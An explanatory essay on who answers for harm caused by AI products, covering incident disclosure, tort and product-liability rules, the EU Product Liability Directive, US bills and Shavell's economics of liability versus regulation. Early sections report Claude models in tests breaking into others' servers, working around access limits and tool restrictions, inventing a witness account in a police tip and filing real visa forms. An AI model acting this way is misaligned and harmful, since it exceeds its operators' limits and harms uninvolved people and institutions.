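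A well-equipped outsider can already get a provider's attention. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on 4 August 2026. Anthropic's public explanation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), followed on 23 October, alongside an independent report. This took eleven weeks even though the institute had records of every run for Anthropic to study.

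### What providers publish about use

Providers can also look for harm themselves and publish what they find. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes selected cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people misused its models. For each case, the company tries to estimate how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of the harm. Application developers can use such cases to decide what to watch for. But the report is about people who set out to cause harm. A provider may be able to see such misuse in the requests it receives, whereas a faulty transcript that leads to someone losing a job looks like any other transcript.

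In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This was partly because the 2025 test was tougher, with added questions about usage data and monitoring, and covered different companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. The use and impact of models after release was among the areas where companies disclosed least, along with training data and computing power. IBM scored 95, so a high score is achievable, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

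The index measures disclosure, so a high score doesn't prove that a company acts on complaints. But without information about use, outsiders can't tell how common a harm is. Two complaints would be alarming among 200 users but might mean almost nothing among 200 million.

### A false tip, found ten weeks later

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents that nobody outside the company seems to have noticed at the time. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models had run commands on other people's servers by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on one of their tools.

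One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its commercial models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July, the model came across a page about an unsolved killing with a form for witnesses. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

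Here too, the incident had more than one cause. The model invented a witness's account. Its instructions banned logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic had also let it work on live websites. Changing any one of these would probably have kept the tip from reaching the police.

The police could have raised the alarm, but the email about the tip went to spam and nobody passed it on for investigation. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it. Anthropic told the police in early October and published its account on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

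In a separate episode, described in Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), one dated from May and nineteen from August, and the department had not processed any of them when the problem came to light. If Anthropic had found the May application promptly, it might have prevented the other nineteen.

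Searches of logs can miss incidents. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) for break-ins during security tests. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and one of these contained a break-in from January. The company noticed the gap in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluation organisation, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four break-ins and no others as serious.

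Anthropic published those results on 9 September, nineteen days before it found the false tip. The two findings are compatible, because Anthropic considers the tip much less serious than a break-in. But what a search finds depends heavily on what the company has decided to look for, and submitting a police tip form, which is an ordinary web page, requires no hacking.

Anthropic says that the incidents it disclosed in October had minimal real-world effects. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It also turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. The company left out the names of the affected organisations and many details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These omissions give other developers less to learn from.

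Anthropic ran the tests itself, so it had the logs. If a customer had given the same model the same task on its own computers, the customer would have had the fullest record. Anthropic might have had only the individual requests and answers, which might not have shown whether the police form was real. The customer would have had to notice the tip, recognise it as a problem with the model, and report it.

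### The White House asks for immediate disclosure

The disclosure came five days after President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force responded that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It called disclosure "not optional" (Cross, 2026, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*) and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

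A rule that companies must report incidents "immediately" doesn't specify when the deadline starts. If it starts when the company discovers an incident, the false tip could have stayed undiscovered in the logs for 72 days without the company breaking the rule. Such a rule could even favour companies that monitor less, unless it also requires some minimum of monitoring. If the deadline starts when the incident happens, companies would have to monitor their models almost continuously. Some laws already set their own reporting deadlines.

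At its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report incidents to the federal government. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to Hoefer, the practices advise companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

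The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also want reports of near-misses, such as an agent that tries to submit a real form while the website happens to be down. Hoefer argues that near-misses can reveal a recurring weakness before it does damage. The definition excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker's hidden instructions, so companies must have some idea of where the fault lies before they know what kind of report to file.

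These arrangements suit the visa forms and the police tip much better than the job interview. A speech model that garbles an applicant's answer is doing its assigned task badly, which is not a control incident. The guidance also covers training and testing, whereas the applicant encounters a finished product. The new process is for AI companies to report to the government, so the applicant still needs a way to reach the AI company.

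Companies may also hesitate to report candidly. Hoefer notes that a good incident report shows what failed, when the company found out, and which safeguards fell short, which would interest a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety engineer. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force has urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. That may encourage companies to tell regulators more, but it would presumably not stop an injured person from suing, so a cautious lawyer might still advise a company to write down as little as possible.

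## Who must compensate the person harmed?

Repairing a model does not compensate people who have already been harmed. Someone injured by an AI product has to show that a particular company is legally responsible and then collect the money, which may be impossible if that company is small or bankrupt. Liability rules differ between countries and between American states. Courts have decided very few cases in which the model provider and the application developer were separate companies.

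### Careless companies and defective products

Negligence and product liability mostly deal with physical injury and damaged property, so this section uses a medical example instead of the interview tool. A rejected applicant would probably rely on discrimination law, as the job seekers suing Workday do. Suppose a small company builds a medicines app on a large provider's foundation model. The app wrongly tells a user that two drugs are safe to take together, and the user ends up in hospital with losses of $100,000.

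The user could sue for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in American law this generally means proving that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury and was closely enough connected to it, and that there was a loss. If the developer had removed a check against a drug database to make the app faster, the user would have a good case against it. The user might also have a case against the provider if its own tests had shown the model missing dangerous drug combinations and the provider had told nobody.

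The connection between breach and injury usually depends on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that this requirement is hard to apply to language models because no developer can predict which false answer a model will give to a new question. One reply is that a company only has to foresee the general kind of failure, and every provider knows that models sometimes invent medical facts. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care but doubts that it helps a court divide fault among several parties. Under California's AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

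Under strict liability, a product's maker can be liable for a defect even if the user doesn't prove that anyone was careless. The user still has to prove the defect and show that it caused the injury. A defect may be a flaw in one item, a dangerous design, or a missing warning. Every copy of a program is normally the same, so disputes about software tend to concern design and warnings. In design cases, many American courts also ask whether a safer design was feasible, which is close to asking what a reasonable company would have done.

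A classic reason for strict liability is that the manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost over all its customers. Nguyen and colleagues report that no American jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability rule for AI products, so claimants have to persuade courts to apply general product liability law to software.

The provider in this example is a component maker, because it supplied a part of someone else's product. American law generally holds a component maker liable if the part itself was defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating the part into the product and that integration made the product defective. Supplying a sound part for a badly designed product is not enough to make it liable.

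It is hard to say when a general-purpose model is a defective part. If it gets one drug question in 500 wrong and its documentation discloses that rate, the provider can argue that the model is sound and the developer should have added a check. Awkwardly, a provider whose engineers help a customer build the app takes on more legal risk than one that sells access and never looks at the result.

### Dividing a loss of $100,000

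Suppose a jury finds the developer 60% at fault, the provider 30%, and the user 10% for ignoring the leaflet in the box. Under comparative negligence, the court deducts the user's share and awards $90,000. (Under the older rule of contributory negligence, which some states keep, the user's 10% would mean no compensation at all.)

If both companies can pay, the developer normally ends up paying $60,000 and the provider $30,000. The rules for dividing the loss matter when one of them cannot pay. The table assumes the developer has no money and no insurance.

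| Rule | What the provider pays | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability: each defendant pays only its own share | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Joint and several liability: the user can collect the whole award from any defendant at fault | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Reallocation: the others divide the missing share in proportion to their own fault | $75,000 | $25,000 |

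Under joint and several liability, the provider can try to recover $60,000 from the developer, but the developer has no money to pay it. With the 51% threshold, only the developer is liable for the whole award. Under reallocation, the court ignores the developer's 60% share of fault and scales up the remaining 40%. The provider's share rises from 30% to 75%, and the user's from 10% to 25%. Nguyen and colleagues found that American law usually reallocates a missing share in proportion to fault and seldom splits it equally.

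Joint and several liability can be very hard on a defendant that did little wrong. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the victim and one defendant are each 1% at fault, and another defendant is 98% at fault. The victim can collect $99,000 from the first defendant alone. Defenders of the rule usually argue that someone must bear the loss when a defendant cannot pay, and that a company that contributed to the injury should bear it before the person who was hurt. In the medicines example, the provider chose to do business with the developer and could have insisted that it carry insurance, while the user had no way to check whether it did.

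Neither argument helps the user if the jury finds the provider blameless. The user then recovers nothing under any of the four rules, because joint and several liability only increases what a defendant owes if that defendant is already liable.

### What a contract can change

Companies often agree in advance who will bear a loss, using an indemnity, which is a promise by one company to cover another's liability. Suppose the developer has promised to indemnify the provider for any claim about the app, and the user collects the full $90,000 from the provider. The provider can then demand all of it from the developer, not just the $60,000 that matches the developer's share of the fault. If the developer is bankrupt, the provider bears the loss despite the promise.

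A contract between the provider and the developer can also cap what one owes the other. Suppose the user collects $90,000 from the developer, and the developer could normally recover $30,000 of that from the provider. If the contract limits the provider's liability to a year's fees, and the developer paid $5,000 in fees that year, the developer recovers only $5,000 and bears the other $85,000.

Neither arrangement reduces the user's award, because the user never agreed to either. But the user may have accepted the app's own terms, which can require private arbitration of disputes. In October 2024, the federal court in Maryland paused *Battle v. Microsoft*, a lawsuit about a Bing chatbot that Microsoft had built on OpenAI's GPT-4, for arbitration. Someone injured by a product they never signed up for usually has no such contract with the company.

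Nguyen and colleagues regard the split of liability between a model's developer and its deployer as mainly a matter for contract, since two corporations are well placed to negotiate. That is reasonable for Microsoft and OpenAI. But a start-up that buys access online probably has to accept the provider's standard terms, and may learn how much of the risk it took on only after someone is injured.

### Who has been sued, and in what role?

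Companies have had trouble avoiding responsibility for what their chatbots tell customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot, which had promised a passenger a discount, was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline as responsible for the chatbot as for the rest of its website. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues more generally in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat an AI agent as acting for whoever deploys it, just as it treats a human employee.

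In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. Google had argued that users can check the answers and generally know not to trust AI blindly. According to Schneier, the court rejected both defences and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The court treated the summaries as Google's own text. Google's system writes new text, whereas a traditional search engine mainly points to what other people have written.

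Schneier writes that the ruling could be devastating for the feature if it holds. He cites tests in which about 10% of the summaries contained mistakes, and calculates that this amounts to 16,000 faulty summaries a second. That figure assumes that every search produces a summary, and most mistakes harm nobody, but even a small fraction of that number could lead to many lawsuits. In Ontario, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

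In the German case, Google was the model provider, the application developer and the deployer, so the court did not have to choose among these roles. If a restaurant review site published false summaries written by another company's model, the same reasoning would suggest that the site was liable, but it would not settle whether the model's provider was liable too.

OpenAI also had all three roles in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court in August 2025. They alleged negligence and, under strict liability, a defective design and inadequate warnings. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The dispute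 is about the design of one company's product, so a verdict either way would reveal little about suppliers. The same is true of a newer lawsuit against Google. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reports allegations that Google's Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan suicide.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest to testing a supplier's liability. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with one of these characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked at Google, and Garcia alleged that Google had contributed to the technology behind the app. Google replied that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any of its components.

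In May 2025, the federal court allowed most of the claims to continue. It held that the app was a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. It also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The court allowed the component-maker claim against Google because Garcia had alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. It also let a claim that Google had aided and abetted the harm proceed.

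At that stage, a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would make a valid claim. No court decided whether the app was defective or what Google had done. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and several others (Maggie Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The amount is secret. Later claimants can still use the ruling, since it suggests that a model supplier can be sued as a component maker, but other courts do not have to follow it.

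### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Nine months after agreeing to settle, Character Technologies filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company reorganise or sell itself under court supervision. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed high costs, "potential litigation related liabilities" and its dealings with regulators. The lawsuits were probably not the main cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the chief executive's declaration, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing power between January and August and was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

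A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with unpaid claims must file them in the bankruptcy case, where secured lenders and the costs of the case are paid first. Injured people usually share what is left with the other ordinary creditors. They generally cannot pursue the buyer either, because the company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026).

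The company held its auction at the start of December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a newly formed company, as the winning bidder for the app, with an offer of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the larger bid at $24.7 million, so the two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash. That is less than the reported debt, even before lawyers' and bankers' fees, so ordinary creditors may well receive only part of what they are owed. The court still has to approve the sales. A hearing is set for 7 and 8 December, and completion is expected around the end of the month.

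How the bankruptcy affects the families who settled depends largely on whether they have already been paid and how much of the money came from Google. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the filings it reviewed about how the bankruptcy would treat the lawsuits. People who were harmed but have not yet sued are in a worse position. They can still consider suing Google, since the pause on lawsuits normally protects only the bankrupt company, but they would have to prove what Garcia only alleged.

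Someone harmed by a recent version of the app may not have even that option. To save money, Character Technologies stopped developing its own foundation models and began adapting open-weight models made by others. The maker of an open model may never have had any contact with the company, let alone helped to build its app. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers to assign responsibility for AI roughly as medieval English law did for animals. They compare an open model that thousands of people copy and modify to a fox, which has no owner. The model's creator could still be liable for sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness, but responsibility would otherwise be diffuse.

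The sale also affects evidence. The attorneys general of 42 states have tried to block it over the privacy of users' conversations, and say that 2.1 million of the accounts belong to minors. The company says it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18, or any associated data, to Smirks and Pangs. This protects children's privacy, but a chat history may be the best evidence a child has of what the app did, so somebody has to preserve those records for future claims.

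### When jurors blame the machine

In all the examples so far, people and companies share 100% of the fault. Many people also blame the AI system itself, which cannot pay damages or be a defendant. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame when a court cannot assign it to the system.

They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four stories:

- Criminals cloned a woman's voice from her TikTok videos and staged a fake kidnapping.
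- A man with kidney problems followed an AI-written weight-loss plan that a friend had given him, and ignored its advice to see a doctor.
- An editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it.
- An AI system deleted business files from a server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups.

The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company behind it, and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned some of the rules for dividing a loss and answered a third time, while a calculator showed how much money would be awarded under each answer.

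Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system at least once. Jurors blamed the AI more often when the company had contributed to the harm. About 40% of answers about the leaked manuscript blamed the AI, compared with about 10% of those about the weight-loss plan. Jurors who saw everyday AI systems as more humanlike were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI.

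Three jurors each initially assigned 10% of the fault for the manuscript to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI system. The table shows how they divided the fault once the AI was excluded. The last two columns apply their answers to a $100,000 loss, assuming the editor cannot pay.

| Juror | Author | Company | Editor | Author collects under proportionate liability | Author collects under joint and several liability |
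|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| B | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| C | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Juror A moved all of the AI's fault to the company. Juror B divided it among the company, the author and the editor in proportion to their original shares. Juror C reduced the company's share below its original level and gave more to both the author and the editor, so the company benefited from the discovery that its AI system could not be at fault.

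Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame goes to someone other than the company. If the company should have absorbed that whole share, as with juror A, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). The leaked blame went to the victim alone in 23, to the user alone in 31, and to both in 17. If scaling up everyone's share is acceptable, as with juror B, blame leaked in only 26 of 95 answers (27%).

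The lower figure is better evidence that jurors favour the company, because a juror who keeps the proportions the same has not changed their mind about anyone. The higher figure depends on the assumption that a company should answer for its AI system as an employer does for an employee. That position is legally defensible, but the jurors had not been given it. About a quarter of the answers also came from the kidnapping and weight-loss stories, where jurors had little reason to move blame to the company because the researchers had intended it to have no causal role.

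Learning the rules made little difference to jurors' answers. Some of the rules set a threshold at which one percentage point of fault can decide whether the victim gets anything. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold after jurors learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that had learned only about rules without thresholds. One juror lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, which happened to save the victim's claim, and described the change as a "small adjustment".

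Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely impose joint and several liability on those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, because jurors seem unlikely to invent fault to make a wealthy company pay. As the table suggests, this would protect victims when jurors shift blame to a user who cannot pay. It would not help when jurors shift blame to the victim, whose award shrinks with or without joint and several liability.

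The jurors answered without hearing lawyers or deliberating, so a real jury might behave differently. The experiment also treats the model provider and the deployer as one company, so it does not show how jurors would divide blame between the provider and the developer of the medicines app. Removing the AI from the list might shift blame to either firm. If the developer is insolvent, where the blame shifts could decide whether the user receives most of the award or nothing.

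### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law has moved further towards strict liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on a company's servers. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older products.

The Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable without proof of carelessness. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer included the component in the product and it made the product defective. For the medicines app, the developer would be the manufacturer and the model provider could be the component maker. The provider has a defence if the defect came from the app's design or the developer's instructions. When both are liable, the user can collect the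 full compensation from either. No contract between the companies, or with the user, can exclude or limit that right.

An application developer can also become the manufacturer of a model it did not train. Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards might well count as a substantial modification. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. This exemption should protect a volunteer who publishes a model, but it less clearly protects a large company that gives away weights to attract customers. A business that builds a commercial product on an exempt model is still liable for that product.

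Proving a defect in a model is difficult for someone who has only a chat history and a hospital bill. Under the Directive, if the user of the medicines app presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets.

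The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the user has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. If the technology is so complex that the user would have excessive difficulty proving the defect or its connection to the injury, even with the company's documents, the user has to show only that it is likely, and the court then presumes it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

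A provider that controls its model after release is also responsible for defects that appear later, including those caused by an update or by the lack of a necessary security update. It may avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. Providers of language models will probably rely on it, but it would be hard to apply to false medical answers, because everyone in the industry knows that models produce them.

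The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the owner did not use for work. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. A family like Sewell Setzer's could bring a claim under it, but a job applicant rejected because of a faulty transcript could not. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a planned companion directive meant to make fault-based AI claims easier, so the applicant depends on national law and anti-discrimination rules.

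### Two proposals in Congress

The United States has no comparable national law. Colorado requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases, but most states rely on their general rules. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. Two proposals from autumn 2026 address agents, and both would apply to more than just the company running the agent.

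Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm caused by their agents, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, covers only hacking incidents but would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable to criminal as well as civil penalties, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

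The break-ins by Claude during security tests would be an obvious case for the Hawley–Murphy bill. Anthropic both developed the model and ran the tests, so it would be the main target in either role. If a customer had been running the agent, the bill could have applied to the customer as operator and to Anthropic as developer. The false homicide tip involved no hacking, but if police had acted on it and arrested an innocent person, that person would have been a third party of the kind the CLAIM Act is meant to help.

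A user harmed by their own agent seems to fall outside the main purpose of both. Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend after the organisers threatened to bar him. Yao would have courts use the agent's log to find where it went beyond what he had authorised, which included contacting people but not committing him to a large payment.

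Neither proposal would change much for the user of the medicines app, who was hurt by a wrong answer and not by an agent's action. If Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

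## When does prevention work better than liability after harm?

Companies pay compensation only after someone is harmed, but expecting to pay it gives them a reason to be careful. A government can rely on lawsuits to make AI products safer, or it can tell companies in advance which precautions to take. Economists have compared the two methods for decades, mostly for factories, cars and pollution. In autumn 2026, which to use for AI became a public dispute in the United States.

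### Shavell's four considerations

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that decide which method controls a risk better:

- who knows more about the risk, the company or a public authority
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause
- whether the company might escape a lawsuit for that harm
- how much each method costs to administer

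Liability has the advantage when the company knows more than the regulator, because the company can choose precautions that suit its own product. Regulation works better if the company has limited assets or a good chance of not being sued, since either weakens the threat of having to pay. Administrative costs can favour either method.

Shavell concluded that societies are broadly sensible in leaving typical accidents mainly to the courts and closely regulating activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. AI products pose both kinds of risk. A wrong answer about two drugs resembles an ordinary accident, while a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is more like a dangerous chemical plant.

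### A precaution that costs 10

Suppose the developer of the medicines app can add a check against a drug database for $10,000. The check cuts the chance of a $100,000 loss from 20% to 5%. The expected loss falls from $20,000 to $5,000, so the check is worth buying because it saves $15,000, more than its price.

Whether the developer buys it depends on how much of that 15 the developer itself would save. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company under strict liability chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise:

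x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, *h* is the harm, *q* is the chance that the company is sued, and *y* is the company's assets. The best choice for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. The two expressions match only if the company is certain to be sued and can pay in full.

The table applies this to the drug check. It also shows the result under negligence, assuming courts would treat the check as reasonable care.

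| Situation | Saving under strict liability | Does the developer buy the check? | Saving under negligence | Does the developer buy the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All victims sue and the developer can pay | 15 | Yes | 20 | Yes |
| Only half of victims sue | 7.5 | No | 10 | Could go either way |
| The developer's assets are 60 | 9 | No | 12 | Yes |
| The developer bears 40% of the loss | 6 | No | 8 | No |

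Adding the check saves a developer more under negligence, because a careful developer pays no damages, whereas under strict liability it still pays for the accidents the check fails to prevent. But this works only if the court can tell that a reasonable developer would have added the check and that this one did not.

Negligence also gives a careful company little reason to limit how widely it sells a risky product. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that courts generally judge how carefully a company acted, not how much of the activity it engaged in. Suppose the app is worth 3 to everyone involved after the cost of the check, but still causes an expected loss of 5 to other people. Strict liability would lead the developer to withdraw the app, but under negligence the developer could keep selling it.

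Courts can make up for missing lawsuits by increasing damages. If only half of victims sue, doubling the damages restores the full incentive to prevent harm. However, a developer with assets of 60 can't pay damages of 100, so it can't pay the doubled damages of 200 either.

When the developer bears only 40% of the loss, the model provider might bear the other 60%, and would then save 9 if the developer added the check. The provider could offer to pay half the cost. Each company would then spend 5, while the developer would save 6 and the provider would save 9. Two large companies might well make such a deal, but a start-up that buys access online on standard terms probably won't get the chance.

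A regulator could avoid all these problems by requiring the check, but a broad rule would also impose it on apps that don't need it. If the rule covered every app built on a language model, the developer of a garden-planning app would have to spend 10 on a drug database that prevents no harm. Under liability alone, the developer would rightly have skipped it. If every app covered is like either the medicines app, where the check brings a net gain of 5, or the gardening app, where it wastes 10, the rule does more good than harm only if more than two-thirds are medicines apps.

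The regulator could limit the rule to apps that answer medical questions, but it would need to know enough about the products to identify them. In Shavell's model, the regulator doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it sets one standard based on the average. Companies that could do less harm than average then spend too much on care, and those that could do more spend too little.

Combining regulation with liability is usually better than using either alone. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would need without lawsuits, and the threat of liability pushes riskier companies to exceed it. But in the economic model, regulation is unnecessary if victims always sue and companies can always pay. Liability adds nothing to regulation if the threat is too weak to make any company exceed the standard.

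### Providers and developers under the four considerations

Two considerations favour liability for application developers. Developers usually know much more about their products than a public authority does. The interview company, for example, knows which dialects its applicants speak. Detailed rules for thousands of different products would also fit many of them badly, as with the gardening app.

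A provider has private test results and training data that an authority lacks, but it may know little about how people use its model. An authority that collects incident reports from several providers could notice a danger before any one of them does. In an extension of Shavell's model, companies that underestimate a risk take even less care than they would under weak liability alone, and a regulator with better information can correct this. Uniform standards also work better when companies pose similar risks, which is more likely among a few providers of large general-purpose models than across all the products built on them.

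Developers often lack the money to pay for the harm they cause. Character Technologies, for example, went bankrupt owing more than its asset sales are likely to raise. A large provider could easily pay the medicines user's $100,000, but Shavell notes that even large firms can often do more harm than they can pay for. One response is to make a richer company liable for harm caused by a poorer one that it partly controls. A provider that had to pay for its customers' accidents would have a reason to check what those customers do, although a provider of open weights has little control over its users.

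The developer is easier to find and sue than the provider, because its name is on the app. The provider is further from the harm, and a victim who sues it must show that the fault was in the model. Both can escape liability if each person's loss is small. If a faulty interview score costs an applicant $2,000 and a lawsuit costs $10,000, nobody sues, so the company has no financial reason to spend even $20 on preventing the error. A class action like the one sought against Workday can change this by combining many small claims.

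Lawsuits are expensive too. Shavell reports estimates that legal and other administrative costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. At that rate, the medicines user's $90,000 award would involve at least another $90,000 in costs. But these costs arise only after a harm, while inspectors have to be paid even in years when nothing goes wrong. Shavell (2012) showed that this gives negligence a built-in cost advantage and also allows courts to examine a company's conduct in more detail than a regulator would. An authority could inspect a handful of large providers fairly cheaply, but inspecting every developer would cost far more.

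Liability generally works better for application developers than for model providers, as long as the developers have enough money or insurance to cover the harm. The case for prevention is strongest for providers, because their faults can be hard to trace and can also cause more harm than they could pay for.

### The dispute of September and October 2026

In September 2026, several people in the AI industry gave unusually grave warnings. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused technology companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at no more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and suggested they would need government support to coordinate and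 make safety standards binding.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the government would not give these companies a "liability shield". He said they could not warn of extinction and then ask someone else to take responsibility, and that they "can slow down any time they want to". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, also argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules.

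Senator Hawley complained on 17 September that AI executives wanted an antitrust exemption as a reward for their warnings. Such an exemption could let competitors agree on safety measures without breaking competition law, but by itself it would not stop an injured person from suing them.

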